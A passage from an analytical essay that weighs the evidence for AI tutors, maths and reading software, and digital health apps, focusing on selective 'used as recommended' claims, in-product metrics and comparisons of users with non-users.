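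The 17 percent figure applies to one model, GPT-4, and one way of using it. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models are much better at maths. This could make them better tutors, but it also makes the answers students copy more likely to be correct, so it's hard to say whether a trial with a newer model would find more harm or less.

Students can also get help from a chatbot while using software that has no AI tutor. Rismanchian and colleagues looked for signs of this in ALEKS, an adaptive maths platform with more than four million students a year. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which makes ALEKS. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require reading and adjusting a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT came out, the time college students spent learning word problems fell by 27 percent relative to graph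 problems.

The researchers then looked at the placement test that ALEKS gives to new college students. Because an adaptive test gives different people different questions, they used only the extra questions that the software picks regardless of how the student is doing. Over the same period, the odds of a correct answer on word problems, relative to graph problems, fell by 25 percent on supervised tests and rose by 85 percent on unsupervised ones. If students used to get half of the word problems right, and nothing changed on the graph problems, they would now get 43 percent right with supervision and 65 percent without it.

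The study neither assigned AI use at random nor observed it. The supervised result rests on 6,698 answers, and its size is very uncertain, with a confidence interval running from a 2 percent fall in the odds to a 44 percent fall. But a weaker intake of students or a worse curriculum would not easily explain why scores rose only when students were unsupervised. The finding is also a little more believable because it is bad news for a company that sells an online test. A log of correct answers can't show whether a student had a chatbot open in another window.

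### Performance and learning

Learning scientists distinguish performance, which is what a student can do during practice, from learning, which is a lasting change that the student can use later. Hints, having just seen a similar question, and knowing which method the exercise is about all temporarily raise performance. A student who has done eight fraction divisions in a row doesn't need to work out that the ninth needs the same method. In an exam two weeks later, she has to recognise the type of problem and remember what to do.

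Scores inside learning software and performance without it can move in opposite directions. Recalling a method from memory is slower and less accurate than reading it off a worked example, but students who do it tend to remember the method longer. The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork call obstacles of this kind "desirable difficulties", but a student who is completely stuck may learn nothing and come to dislike maths.

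When students under the mastery rule made a mistake, NUMI's AI tutor added almost three minutes to the time they took to reach their next correct answer, but it reduced the number of attempts they needed by about one. It also raised the chance that their next attempt was correct from 32 to 40 percent. A week later, the gain was about 3 points on the question where it was clearest.

Khan Academy relies on a similar short-term measure to improve Khanmigo. *How Khan Academy Is Building a Better AI Tutor* describes about 20 product tests between October 2025 and April 2026. One of the main metrics was the share of tutored students who got the next problem right unaided. Giving Khanmigo a summary of the student's recent right and wrong answers raised this figure by 3.4 percent. A brief review of earlier skills the student had not yet mastered raised it by 2.7 percent.

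Khan Academy calls the measure "a direct measure of independent learning transfer", which seems too strong for a problem that comes straight after a similar one. In NUMI, there was both an immediate gain and a delayed one, though the delayed gain was less than half the size. This supports Khan Academy's method only weakly, because NUMI students could ask for a hint before their next attempt and the delayed gain may be partly due to chance.

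### Trials that found benefits, and one that found harm

Not all later trials match the exam result for plain GPT-4. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes to study part of an economics textbook. Some had only the text, while others also had a GPT-4-based tutor for either the whole session or the last 15 minutes. All then took the same 25-question test without the book or the tutor, earning 25 cents per correct answer. The researchers blocked the rest of the internet and excluded two participants who had kept a study window open during the test.

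Students with the tutor scored 0.23 SD higher than those without. The group with the tutor throughout gained 0.34 SD, while the group that read on their own before getting access gained 0.13 SD, which was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected the delayed-access group to do best. The difference between the two tutor groups was only marginally significant.

The tasks probably explain part of the contrast with the earlier trial. Students practising maths with plain GPT-4 could ask it for the answer and hand that in, whereas the Berlin students had nothing to hand in while they studied, so the chatbot could only help them understand the text. They took the test without help immediately afterwards, and some of the gain might have faded within a week. The test was separate from the tutor, although a co-founder of acemate, the company that makes the tutor, collaborated on the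 study.

At Harvard, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, 2025) randomly assigned college students to learn material from a custom AI tutor or in an active-learning class, where students work on problems instead of mainly listening. A well-taught class is a tougher comparison than a textbook. The students learned significantly more with the tutor, in less time, and said they felt more engaged and motivated, so the measures of satisfaction and learning agreed. However, the researchers designed both the tutor and the trial, and their summary of the results gives no score from an outside exam or from a test weeks later. The trial is therefore good evidence that a carefully built tutor can teach a lesson well, but weaker evidence about what students will remember at the end of the course.

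Tutor CoPilot gives human tutors suggestions while they work with a student. Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it in a randomised trial, which Oreopoulos and colleagues describe in their review. Students whose tutors had the AI were more likely to master maths topics, and the gains were especially large when the tutor had a low initial rating. The headline outcome was therefore topic mastery within the tutoring programme, and the review mentions no outside test. NUMI is a reason to hesitate before assuming that this extra mastery lasts.

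There is a reason to trust the rise in topics mastered more than a streak of correct answers on NUMI. Tutors with the AI asked more guiding questions and were less likely to give away the answer. Giving away fewer answers should, if anything, lower the number of topics students appear to master, but the number rose, which suggests that at least some of the learning was real. An end-of-year exam would be a much better test.

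Course grades come closer to what students care about, and the one large trial that used them found harm. The University of Maryland had developed an AI assistant that it planned to offer to all 40,000 of its students. First, the researcher Jing Liu randomly assigned 15 of 30 professors to add the assistant to their courses in autumn 2025 (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). Among sections of the same course, access reduced final grades by 0.37 SD and participation on the university's course website by 0.90 SD, according to the study's abstract (quoted in Bartanen, 2026, *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*). If grades follow a bell curve, the drop in grades would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

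The trial had 2,379 students, but it randomized professors, of whom there were only 30. A few harsh markers in one group could therefore affect the results, although comparing sections of the same course helps. Professors also knew whether their own class had the assistant. The university could have seen a warning in its own logs, because participation dropped. But if the assistant drew students away from readings and exercises that had been teaching them something, a count of messages to the assistant would still have looked healthy.

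### When help starts to count towards mastery

Khan Academy may soon change what it counts as a correct answer. *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (Barshay, 2026) reports that its founder, Sal Khan, plans to give students credit for working with Khanmigo after a mistake. A second try with the tutor's help would count toward one of the five correct answers a student needs. The plan responds to low use of the tutor, which Khan Academy had noticed in its own data and the Tennessee trial confirmed. The organisation has already moved Khanmigo into the exercise page, where it appears automatically after a wrong answer.

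This seems reasonable as teaching. NUMI's best results came from students who got help right after a mistake and had to keep going, and credit for correcting an error gives students a reason to do it. But it also gives a student in a hurry a reason to click through the conversation until the problem is done. How much students learn from the new rule will depend on whether it is more common for them to work on their errors or click through.

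Counting corrected answers as right would work like lowering the pass mark. In a simplified example, an exercise has five questions and students must get all five right. A student who is right 80 percent of the time has a 33 percent chance of passing. If one wrong answer counts as right once she has corrected it with the tutor, and the correction always succeeds, her chance rises to 74 percent, though she knows no more maths than before. For a student who is right 60 percent of the time, it rises from 8 to 34 percent. Khan Academy's real rules are more complicated, and the increase might be smaller, but the chance of passing would still rise.

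A district could then no longer compare its skills per student with earlier years. Comparisons between schools in the same year would suffer too, because schools can switch Khanmigo off. Students without it would still have to get all their answers right on their own, so their school would probably report fewer skills than a similar school with the tutor on. Yamkovenko and Weatherholtz's estimate of how skills learned on Khan Academy relate to gains on the MAP test would also go out of date, because a skill would be easier to earn under the new rule and would probably predict a smaller gain.

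Alpha School faced a similar choice about students who master a unit twice. It gives credit only the first time, partly because counting repeats "would give false progress data", according to its *Why Students Only Receive Credit for Mastery Once*. Staff can still follow the repeat work in a separate tracker. Khan Academy could give students the credit and still protect the comparison by continuing to publish the number of skills that students complete without the tutor's help. That number would still be an in-product metric, and it could shift if students relied more on Khanmigo, but it would measure the same thing from year to year.

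## What do claims about students who "used it as recommended" show?

In August 2022, three researchers at Khan Academy published a study of students in 99 school districts. Only 4.7 percent of the students had used the program as recommended, for at least 30 minutes a week. Those students had gained 0.26 SD, about three times what the Tennessee trial later found for everyone assigned to Khan Academy in the better of its two years.

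Laurence Holt reviewed claims of this kind for Education Next in 2024 and found the same wording in studies of three competing maths programs. The studies reported effects of 0.20 SD for DreamBox (2016), 0.22 SD for i-Ready (2019) and 0.14 SD for IXL (2023), each for students who used the program as recommended or as designed. Holt says the share of students who do this is similarly low for the other products and usually appears in a footnote, if at all. He called this the five percent problem, and education researchers now use the name.

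### What the other 95 percent do to the average

A company can fairly say that its program won't help a student who never opens it. A school that buys the program for everyone, though, needs to know how much its students will gain on average, and for that it needs the share who reach the recommended dosage. If the 4.7 percent gained 0.26 SD and nobody else gained anything, then

average effect = 0.047 × 0.26 + 0.953 × 0 = 0.012 SD

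An effect of 0.012 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to about halfway between the 50th and the 51st.

A student who practises for 20 minutes a week probably learns something, so zero is probably too low an estimate for the other students. If they gained 0.05 SD each, the average would be 0.06 SD, five times what it would be if they gained nothing. The claim about recommended use can't help a school choose between these averages, because it leaves out nearly all of the students.

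Holt explains that US rules on federal money for low-income schools require evidence from a sample of at least 300 students but set no minimum for the share of all students in that sample. If 4.7 percent of students used a program as recommended, a company could find 300 of them by collecting data on about 6,400 students.

### Who the heavy users are

The 0.26 SD may also be too high for the students it does describe. It doesn't take much self-selection to produce a gap of that size. Suppose a program teaches nothing, and the amount that students use it follows a bell curve. The top 4.7 percent are then about 2.2 SD above everyone else in usage. If usage has a correlation of just 0.12 with the scores that students would have got anyway, the heavy users will outscore the rest by

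0.12 × 2.2 = 0.26 SD

Comparing students who had similar scores the year before reduces that correlation, but doesn't remove it if some of them have since become more motivated or moved to a better teacher.

Holt's review has some evidence on who these students are. In Washington, DC, the heaviest users of Zearn, another maths program, were more likely to be white or Asian and to come from high-income areas. Another study of Zearn found that heavy users were more likely to believe they could improve at maths. Its researchers concluded that the program had caused this belief, but students who already hold it may practise more. The Khan Academy study found no particular pattern across student groups, which is somewhat reassuring, although two students from the same group can differ greatly in how much they care about maths.

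Heavy users may also partly be students with well-organised teachers, since the DreamBox study found that usage depended more on what teachers and schools did than on what students preferred. The software can also drive weaker students away. Stacy Marple, a researcher at WestEd, described a class where students avoided the explanatory videos because the program counted watching one as a hint and took off points. A student who needed the videos had a good reason to stop using the program, and would then have dropped out of the group described in the company's headline.

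Ken Koedinger, an expert on education technology at Carnegie Mellon University, told Holt that there is solid evidence that the amount of practice affects learning. So some of the 0.26 SD is probably due to practice, but measuring how much requires someone other than the student to decide who practises.

### Practice on the timetable

The Khanmigo trial did this by putting Khan Academy into remedial lessons that students already had to attend. Schools scheduled these lessons daily for 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of roughly four to eight. Oreopoulos and Low randomised 53 grades across the 18 schools, assigning 28 grades to Khan Academy for two school years, from 2024 to 2026.

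Students in those 28 grades averaged 30 minutes a week on the platform, about what Khan Academy recommends. The average includes students who had already left the remedial sessions. Those still attending in the second year averaged 45 minutes. That was still far below the two hours or more on the timetable, because schools cancelled sessions or used them for other things, such as tests. But a typical student in the trial practised about as much as the top 5 percent had in the 2022 study.

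Scores rose by 0.02 SD in the first year, which is indistinguishable from zero, and by 0.084 SD in the second. Combining the years gives 0.062 SD a year. The last two figures appear in the paper's summary as 0.06 to 0.08 SD. Students practised for almost twice as many hours in the second year, which may explain the better result, but the difference between the years is small enough that it could also be due to chance. The extra cost was a licence of about $15 per student per year, so even a small gain could be good value for a district that already staffs the sessions.

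The students practised, but they didn't talk to the tutor much, even though nearly all of them tried it. In the second year, the researchers could also read what students wrote:

| Kind of message to Khanmigo | Share |
|---|---|
| Short answers to the tutor's own questions | 39.4% |
| Clicks on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Low effort, such as "idk" or asking for the answer | 12.6% |
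| Off-task | 9.3% |

One student asked for an essay on the history of pizza. The short answers are harder to judge because Khanmigo teaches by asking questions, so a student who replies "48" may be doing what the designers intended.

### How 0.08 becomes 0.14

Oreopoulos and Low got their larger figure, 0.14 SD for a full year of active participation, by division. In the second year, students in the Khan Academy grades spent only about 61 percent of their terms in the remedial sessions, because many had caught up and left. If the program affects students only while they attend, the whole 0.084 SD came from that 61 percent of the time, and a full year would have produced

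0.084 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 0.14 SD

This is a standard method, and it is much better than comparing heavy users with light ones, because the 0.084 comes from a comparison in which students did not choose their group. Its weak point is the assumption that students keep none of the benefit after they leave. If they keep some, part of the 0.084 comes from the other 39 percent of the time, and 0.14 is too high.

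The division also adds no evidence. The confidence interval for 0.084 runs from just above zero to about 0.16, and dividing both ends gives an interval from just above zero to about 0.28. The 0.14 comes from the better of the two years. The same method gives 0.02 SD for the first year and 0.09 SD for both years together.

Khan leads with 0.14 in his post about the trial, calling it "the number I want to anchor on". He also gives the 0.06 and 0.08 and explains what they measure, which is more than most of the companies in Holt's review did. But he wrongly says the researchers got 0.14 when they "isolated only the students who stayed" in the remedial program for the whole second year. They avoided that comparison because the students who gain most are the first to leave. When they ran a version of it across both years as a check, the effect was 0.039 SD per term, compared with 0.040 in the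 full sample. That version is probably biased against Khan Academy for the same reason, but it doesn't support a figure nearly twice as large.

Khan also suggests that the 0.14 might have been higher if the students who left had stayed and kept improving. But dividing by 0.61 already accounts for the time they spent outside the sessions, so the 0.14 should already include most of that extra gain.

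Khan is right that the trial measured what Khan Academy adds to a district's existing tools, since the comparison classes in 14 of the 18 schools used other maths software. The 0.14 figure is somewhat useful to a district that wants to know what a full year in the sessions does for a struggling student. The 0.08 figure is better for budgeting, since students in other districts will also leave the sessions when they catch up.

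### Was it the tutor or the practice?

Oreopoulos and Low also divided the effect by hours of practice and got 0.0072 SD per hour, which is within the range of 0.0047 to 0.0086 from an earlier study of Khan Academy practice without the AI tutor. Practice alone could therefore account for the whole gain.

The hourly rate also gives a rough check on the 2022 claim. A student who practised for 30 minutes a week over a 36-week school year would gain about 0.13 SD at the Tennessee rate, half of the reported 0.26. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the Tennessee students were behind in maths and most of the control schools had other software. But we would expect a gap in this direction if part of the 0.26 came from differences between heavy users and other students rather than from the practice itself.

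Within the Khan Academy grades, students who brought one more skill a week to proficiency scored 0.015 SD higher at the end of term. The number of chats with Khanmigo made no difference once the researchers controlled for skills. This too compares students who chose to do more with students who chose to do less, so it is only weak evidence. Barshay concluded that the tutor "didn't add anything". That is slightly more than the trial can establish, because no group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo. A small benefit for the few students who used the tutor seriously would be very hard to detect in these data.

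The trial tested a 2023 version of Khanmigo. For most of the two years, students had to click an icon to open the chat. In *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, a story from the education news site Chalkbeat republished by WSB-TV, Khan called the chatbot "a non-event" for many students. He compared it to a tutor who waits at the back of a classroom for someone to ask for help.

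On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat open automatically shortly after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it. A larger redesign, in which Khanmigo also prompts students to explain how they got an answer, reached school districts after the trial ended. If students ask for help before trying a problem, Khanmigo now gives them little more than a hint and some encouragement.

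The January result suggests that making the tutor more visible isn't enough. The redesign may do better because it offers help as soon as a student makes a mistake, as the tutor on NUMI did. Nobody has yet published a trial of the redesign, and the Tennessee figures shouldn't count as evidence for or against it.

In *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan acknowledged that the first version had not changed learning as much as he had hoped, but added that "for students who engaged, Khanmigo did what we designed it to do". This repeats the claim about recommended use without giving a number. It also describes what the chatbot did, such as probing students' reasoning, and does not show whether those students learned more than they would have from practice alone.

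### An AI reading tutor that children rarely opened

Two trials by Stanford researchers, reported in *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026), found that scheduling time for practice does not always lead pupils to practice. The trials involved 174 pupils in after-school programs in one district and 181 pupils during the school day in another. All of them had the same AI reading tutor, with at least two 30-minute sessions planned each week. The company behind the tutor said that children typically start to benefit at 30 minutes of use a week.

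Some children in each group, chosen at random, also had a human helper, either a member of the after-school staff or a middle-school student who was good at English. The helpers did not teach reading. They checked in with the children, encouraged them and fixed technical problems. This left only about 15 minutes of each session for the software, so one might expect these children to have used it less than those working alone.

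| | After-school district | In-school district |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils without a helper who ever used the tutor | 61% | 53% |
| Minutes a week without a helper | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Minutes a week added by a helper | +1.0 | +4.4 |
| Stories a week without a helper | 0.28 | 1.14 |
| Stories a week added by a helper | +0.20 | +0.92 |
| Effect on reading scores, SD | −0.05 | −0.13 |

The extra stories amount to increases of 71 and 80 percent in what Robinson and colleagues call engagement, which would look impressive in an advertisement. In the after-school district, a child went from reading about one story every three and a half weeks to one every two weeks. Neither effect on reading scores was statistically significant.

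Usage averages can also leave out the weeks when pupils never logged in. In-school pupils without a helper averaged 25.8 minutes in the weeks when they used the tutor, close to the company's threshold, but 5.2 minutes over all weeks. A company that reported minutes per active user would give the first figure, and a head teacher would reasonably conclude that the program was going well.

The trials provide very little evidence about whether the AI tutor can teach reading, because both groups had it and the comparison measures only what the human helper added. The helpers increased use by about 22 minutes over the whole study in one district and 98 in the other. If an hour of reading practice raised scores as much as an hour of maths practice did in Tennessee, 98 minutes would raise them by about 0.012 SD, but the margin of error in that district was about ±0.28 SD. Even a very good tutor could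 have produced these results. "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out," Carly Robinson, the lead author, said in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*.

The researchers don't know why so many children didn't use the program. Some may have found it dull, and some teachers may have given them more useful work instead. The pupils who did use it tended to be stronger readers and were less likely to receive special education services. If the company reported only on children who reached 30 minutes a week, its results would describe a small group that was already ahead.

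Robinson and colleagues do not name the product, so its maker has not replied publicly. The nearest thing to a reply comes from Amira, a widely used AI reading tutor. Susanna Loeb, one of the four researchers, said that the main finding about AI tutors was very low take-up. Amira's leaders answered that earlier research shows such tutoring can be effective when schools implement it well. Its chief executive, Mark Angel, said in LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* that no other intervention of its kind had faced so many independent tests "with this consistency of positive impact". Both sides could be right, because a tutor may work well for children who use it for half an hour a week while most children use it for five minutes. Claims about tutoring that is "implemented well", like claims about students who "used it as recommended", are incomplete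 without a figure for how often that happens.

### Two problems a week or half an hour?

The maker usually sets the threshold for recommended use, and a lower threshold lets more students count as users. Goblins is a maths practice site with an AI tutor that students can talk to or write to on a virtual whiteboard. About 6,000 middle-school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to it in the 2025–26 school year. Jing Liu, who also ran the Maryland trial that found harm, studied the results. Barshay reports that students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end maths test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all.

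Goblins seems to have the five percent problem too. Half of the students reached two problems a week, but only 6 percent used it for half an hour a week, a more common recommendation for such software.

Goblins uses the more flattering of its usage figures to compare itself with Khan Academy. On its page about Deer Valley, it reports that 55 percent of students reached the level of use linked to strong gains, against 4.7 percent in Khan Academy's 99-district study, or "about twelve times the reach". But the 55 percent is the share of students who met a low threshold measured in problems, while the 4.7 percent is the share who reached half an hour a week. At the half-hour threshold, the figures are 6 percent for Goblins and 4.7 percent for Khan Academy.

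A low threshold isn't misleading in itself. If two problems a week raised scores by 0.11 SD, and half the students did them, the average gain would be about 0.055 SD, more than four times the 0.012 SD in the Khan Academy example. Goblins would then have good reason to advertise its reach, but only if the problems caused the gain.

There are reasons to doubt that they caused all of it. Goblins estimates that two problems take about five minutes, so doing two a week adds up to roughly three hours over a school year. At the Tennessee rate, three hours of practice would produce a gain of about 0.02 SD. Many of the students who passed the threshold probably did more than the minimum, and Goblins may teach more per hour than Khan Academy does, but 0.11 SD is still a lot for so little practice. Students who do the assigned problems every week may well do their other maths homework too, which could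 explain part of the gain.

Which students used Goblins also depended on their teachers. The district encouraged teachers to use it with struggling students, which could make it look less effective than it is. Some teachers assigned it to whole classes, and others skipped it. According to Goblins, the study compared users with similar classmates who had the same teacher. This controls for differences between teachers, but it makes differences in motivation between classmates a more likely explanation for the remaining difference in results.

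Goblins is less careful in its marketing. It says the university found two problems a week to be "as powerful as" a difference in teacher quality, which treats the 0.11 SD as an effect of the software. Barshay states that the study cannot prove this.

The nonprofit Accelerate commissioned the study as part of a group covering about 21,000 students in 14 states. In Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026), Jason Godfrey promised a summary of every study, including the disappointing ones, and noted that districts and companies had agreed to take part before seeing any results. These commitments make it harder to publish only the successes, but they don't remove the choice of threshold within a study or the difference between students who practise and students who don't.

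Accelerate hopes to commission a randomised trial of Goblins. If the trial's main result covers every student assigned to the program, it won't depend on whether two problems or half an hour counts as using Goblins.

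## Do the improvements that health apps report survive a fair comparison?

Teladoc Health, an American telemedicine company, says that people who joined its diabetes program with poorly controlled blood sugar cut their HbA1c by 2.9 percentage points in three months and kept it down for five years. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over about three months. A result above 6.5 percent indicates diabetes, and the risk of complications is highest above 9 percent, roughly where these members started. Perry Health, a competitor, claimed the same 2.9-point drop for members who started at 9 percent or above, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Diabetes management tools not worth the cost, study finds*.

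A blood test is a much better measure than a form in an app, because people can't lower their HbA1c by giving favourable answers. But the figure still needs to be compared with results from people who started just as high and did not join. Many of them will improve too, because their doctors change their medication or because their first test came during an unusually bad spell.

A small trial of 40 people starting insulin suggests how much patients can improve without a remote monitoring tool. Their HbA1c averaged 10.8 percent at the start. Over about three months, it fell by 3.2 points in the group with the tool and by 2.0 points in the group with usual care. A company that followed only its own users would have reported a drop of 3.2 points, although the tool added 1.2. Insulin is a powerful drug, so the same proportions may not apply to Teladoc's members. The five-year claim has another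 weakness, since it presumably covers only people who stayed in the program for five years.

### Eight diabetes tools against usual care

The insulin trial is one of ten comparisons in *Digital Diabetes Management Solutions* (2024), a report by the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a nonprofit evaluator that takes no money from the companies it assesses. PHTI reviewed existing studies of eight widely used products, including Teladoc's and Perry's, and ran no tests of its own.

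PHTI found 37 relevant references on the eight products, but 22 were conference abstracts or posters with too little detail to grade. It judged nine of the other 15 to have a high risk of bias, four a moderate risk and two a low risk. Most studies only followed users over time. Ten compared HbA1c with usual care, and only four of those tested a product from the eight companies. The table shows those four and the insulin trial.

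| Product | Comparison | People | Length | Extra fall in HbA1c, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarioHealth | Matched non-users | 2,267 | 6 months | 0.23 |
| Glooko, with coaching | Randomised | 195 | 6 months | 0.34 |
| Livongo (Teladoc) | Randomised | 119 | 1 year | 0.37, not significant |
| Another tool, for people starting insulin | Usual care | 40 | 3 months | 1.20 |
| Virta | Usual care, not randomised | 349 | 1 year | 1.30 |

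PHTI treated Virta and the insulin trial as special cases. In the remaining studies, HbA1c fell by 0.23 to 0.60 points more than in the comparison groups. Only one study reached 0.5 points, the smallest difference PHTI's clinical advisers considered meaningful. For comparison, the highest doses of metformin, a common diabetes drug, lower HbA1c by about 1.1 points on average.

Some users can benefit even when the average falls below the threshold. If a third of users improved by 1.1 points and the rest didn't improve at all, the average would be 0.37, the same as in the Livongo trial. But an insurer pays for every user, and nobody has shown how to predict who will benefit, except perhaps by starting with people who have very high blood sugar.

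PHTI also says that the benefits fade, but its evidence for this is weaker. In the Livongo trial, the gain people had made after six months was gone by month twelve, but they had spent the second six months on usual care. The trial therefore shows that the benefit did not outlast the program, and it provides little evidence about people who keep using it.

Virta, which coaches people through a very low-carbohydrate diet, had much better results than the other programs. After two years, 71 percent of participants had an HbA1c below 6.5 percent while taking either no diabetes drugs or only metformin. But the participants had chosen the diet, and people willing to give up most carbohydrates may well have improved without Virta. The difference is large enough that self-selection probably doesn't explain all of it. PHTI supported wider use of Virta but rated the evidence as less certain.

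### What a fall in blood sugar is worth

PHTI's cost estimate starts from research finding that total health spending falls by 1.7 percent for each point of HbA1c. Commercially insured Americans with type 2 diabetes cost an average of $17,335 a year, so for a coaching product that adds 0.37 points,

saving per user = 0.37 × 0.017 × $17,335 ≈ $109 a year

The average product of this kind costs $768 a year, and PHTI estimates that it raises net spending by $484 per user. That increase is less than the $659 difference between $768 and $109, apparently because some products also supply test strips that the insurer would otherwise buy.

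The same arithmetic shows why the missing comparison matters so much to a buyer. If Teladoc's program caused the entire 2.9-point improvement, that improvement would be worth about $855 a year, and a $768 product would pay for itself. An improvement of 0.37 points would be worth far less than $768.

The companies objected. In *DTA Responds to the Peterson Health Technology Institute's Evaluation* (2024), the Digital Therapeutics Alliance complained that PHTI had drawn a sweeping conclusion from a few products and had consulted no endocrinologists, the specialists who treat diabetes. The first complaint is partly fair, because PHTI had no qualifying evidence for three of the eight companies and assumed that their products performed like the others. Omada, another of the eight, told Fierce Healthcare that only 30 percent of its members join with a high HbA1c and that the rest are working on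 other things, such as weight or blood pressure. Axios' *Diabetes care vendors say scathing study doesn't tell full story* (2024) reports Omada's objection that PHTI had seen only its four-month studies, and that the company had since sponsored a twelve-month study.

In the most serious objection, which was about money, the alliance said PHTI had intentionally excluded studies based on patients' actual use of health care in favour of a predictive model. One such study, from alliance member DarioHealth, found that the company's users had 23.5 percent fewer hospital admissions than similar non-users. In a blog article, *Can Digital Technologies Help Overcome Diabetes?* (2024), a PHTI representative replied that the institute had reviewed the companies' own studies where available, but that these were also estimates, from selected samples that sometimes had no suitable comparison.

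Both accounts are partly right. PHTI's assessment mentions DarioHealth's 23.5 percent, but its cost model doesn't use it. The model would also miss any saving that doesn't come through HbA1c. PHTI later announced that the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, had reviewed the model and reached results consistent with PHTI's. The review supports the cost model, but it doesn't show whether DarioHealth's users would have stayed out of hospital without the app.

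### The same employees, compared in two ways

An experiment at the University of Illinois shows how misleading a comparison of users with non-users can be, even when the spending data come from insurance claims. The economists Damon Jones, David Molitor and Julian Reif reported it in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (2019). Nearly 5,000 university employees joined the study, and about two-thirds of them, chosen at random, could take part in a wellness program with a health screening, an online questionnaire, classes and cash rewards.

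About 56 percent of those offered the program completed the screening and the questionnaire. The economists first compared them with those who were offered the program but didn't take part, as an ordinary company study would. Participants' medical care cost about $130 a month less. They went to the campus gym almost twice as often and were about half as likely to leave their jobs.

Then they compared everyone who had been offered the program with everyone who had not. Average medical spending differed by less than $10 a month, gym visits hardly differed, and neither difference was statistically significant. Participants already cost less to insure and had healthier habits in the year before the program began.

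The second comparison includes the 44 percent who didn't take part, which dilutes any effect. But dilution can't account for a result this close to zero. If taking part had really saved $130 a month, the average for everyone offered the program would have been lower by

0.56 × $130 ≈ $73 a month

The program got more people screened, but after more than two years the economists found no significant effect on medical spending, productivity or self-reported health. Their confidence intervals were narrow enough to rule out 84 percent of the estimates that earlier studies had reported for medical spending and absence from work.

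DarioHealth's app may still save money, because a diabetes app is a different product from a wellness program. DarioHealth also matched its users with similar non-users, which is better than the crude comparison in Illinois. But matching can account only for what the records contain, and insurance records are unlikely to show how determined someone is to look after themselves. I would want a randomised trial to support the 23.5 percent figure before paying for the app on that basis.

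### When being no better is good enough

PHTI's next assessment, *Virtual Musculoskeletal Solutions* (2024), was much more favorable. It found that programs for joint and muscle pain guided by a physical therapist improved pain and movement about as much as in-person therapy did. PHTI estimated that insurers would save $4.4 million per million members if a quarter of the people who now see a therapist for low back pain switched to one of these programs at $995 a year. It rated the evidence as less certain than the diabetes evidence. Exercise apps with little human involvement helped with pain, but PHTI found no evidence that they restored movement as well as a therapist does.

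What each tool is compared with explains much of the difference between the two verdicts. A diabetes tool is added to usual care, so it has to improve results enough to justify its price, while a virtual therapist can replace clinic visits and only has to match their results for less money. When a program supplemented in-person therapy instead, PHTI found better results for patients but higher total spending.

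PHTI's report on mental health, *Virtual Solutions for Depression and Anxiety* (2025), is harder to reconcile with its report on diabetes. It covers 15 products, none of them assessed as an AI chatbot. Among people who weren't in therapy, scores on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire fell by 6.9 points with self-guided programs. That was 3.9 points more than in the control groups, which must therefore have improved by about 3 points. PHTI called the result clinically meaningful because the 6.9-point fall exceeded 5 points, its threshold for change from a patient's own starting score.

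In the diabetes report, PHTI had applied the threshold to the difference between the groups. By that rule, the depression programs would fail, because the difference was 3.9 points and the threshold is 5. If PHTI had judged the diabetes tools by users' own improvement, as it did the depression programs, every tool with a comparison study would pass, because users' HbA1c fell by at least 0.63 points and the threshold is 0.5. The evidence for the two kinds of product therefore differs less than the verdicts suggest. The depression programs may still be the better buy, because they are cheap and many people with depression get no treatment at all.

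The benefit also depends on what other treatment the patient is getting. Adding digital content to therapy or medication produced only a small improvement that was not statistically significant, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Virtual depression and anxiety programs prove effective but costs vary wildly*. The largest fall in PHTI's summary, 7.7 points, was for products that combine an app with human therapists, but most of the product-specific evidence for these comes from studies with no comparison group, like the BetterHelp figures at the start of this reference.

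### Twenty-three trials, all of them successful

Germany has the largest collection of randomised trials of health apps that had to satisfy a regulator. Doctors there can prescribe approved apps, and public health insurers pay for them. Sippli, Deckert and colleagues (2025), in *Healthcare effects and evidence robustness of reimbursable digital health applications in Germany*, reviewed all 23 approval studies available by March 2024. The apps treat conditions from tinnitus to obesity, but more than half of the studies concerned mental health. All 23 were randomised, although the rules would have accepted less rigorous designs.

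Every study found a statistically significant benefit on its main outcome. The review's summary describes the effects as medium to large, though its own table includes a few that the original researchers called small to medium. The effects range from 0.30 standard deviations (SD) for a depression program to 1.79 SD for an insomnia app tested on 56 people. The depression program deprexis had two trials, and the one with 1,013 people found a smaller effect (0.39 SD) than the one with 163 (0.57 SD).

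The review could include only apps that had won permanent approval, so its record of 23 successes out of 23 is less impressive than it sounds. By June 2025 the regulator had removed six other apps because their makers could not show a benefit. The trials of those six apps are not public, and neither is the number of applications the regulator turned down.

Sippli and colleagues rated all 23 studies as having a high overall risk of bias. The most common problem was how the studies measured outcomes, which carried a high risk of bias in 21 studies, followed by missing data, which did so in 15. Two other reviews of German apps, *PD19 Next Generation Methods* (Kolominsky-Rabas and Dietzel, 2025) and *Assessing the Quality of Evidence Regarding Permanently Listed Digital Health Applications* (Zapp, Mielitz and colleagues, 2026), describe similar weaknesses. These reviews draw on overlapping evidence,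 so they mainly show that reviewers agree and add less new data.

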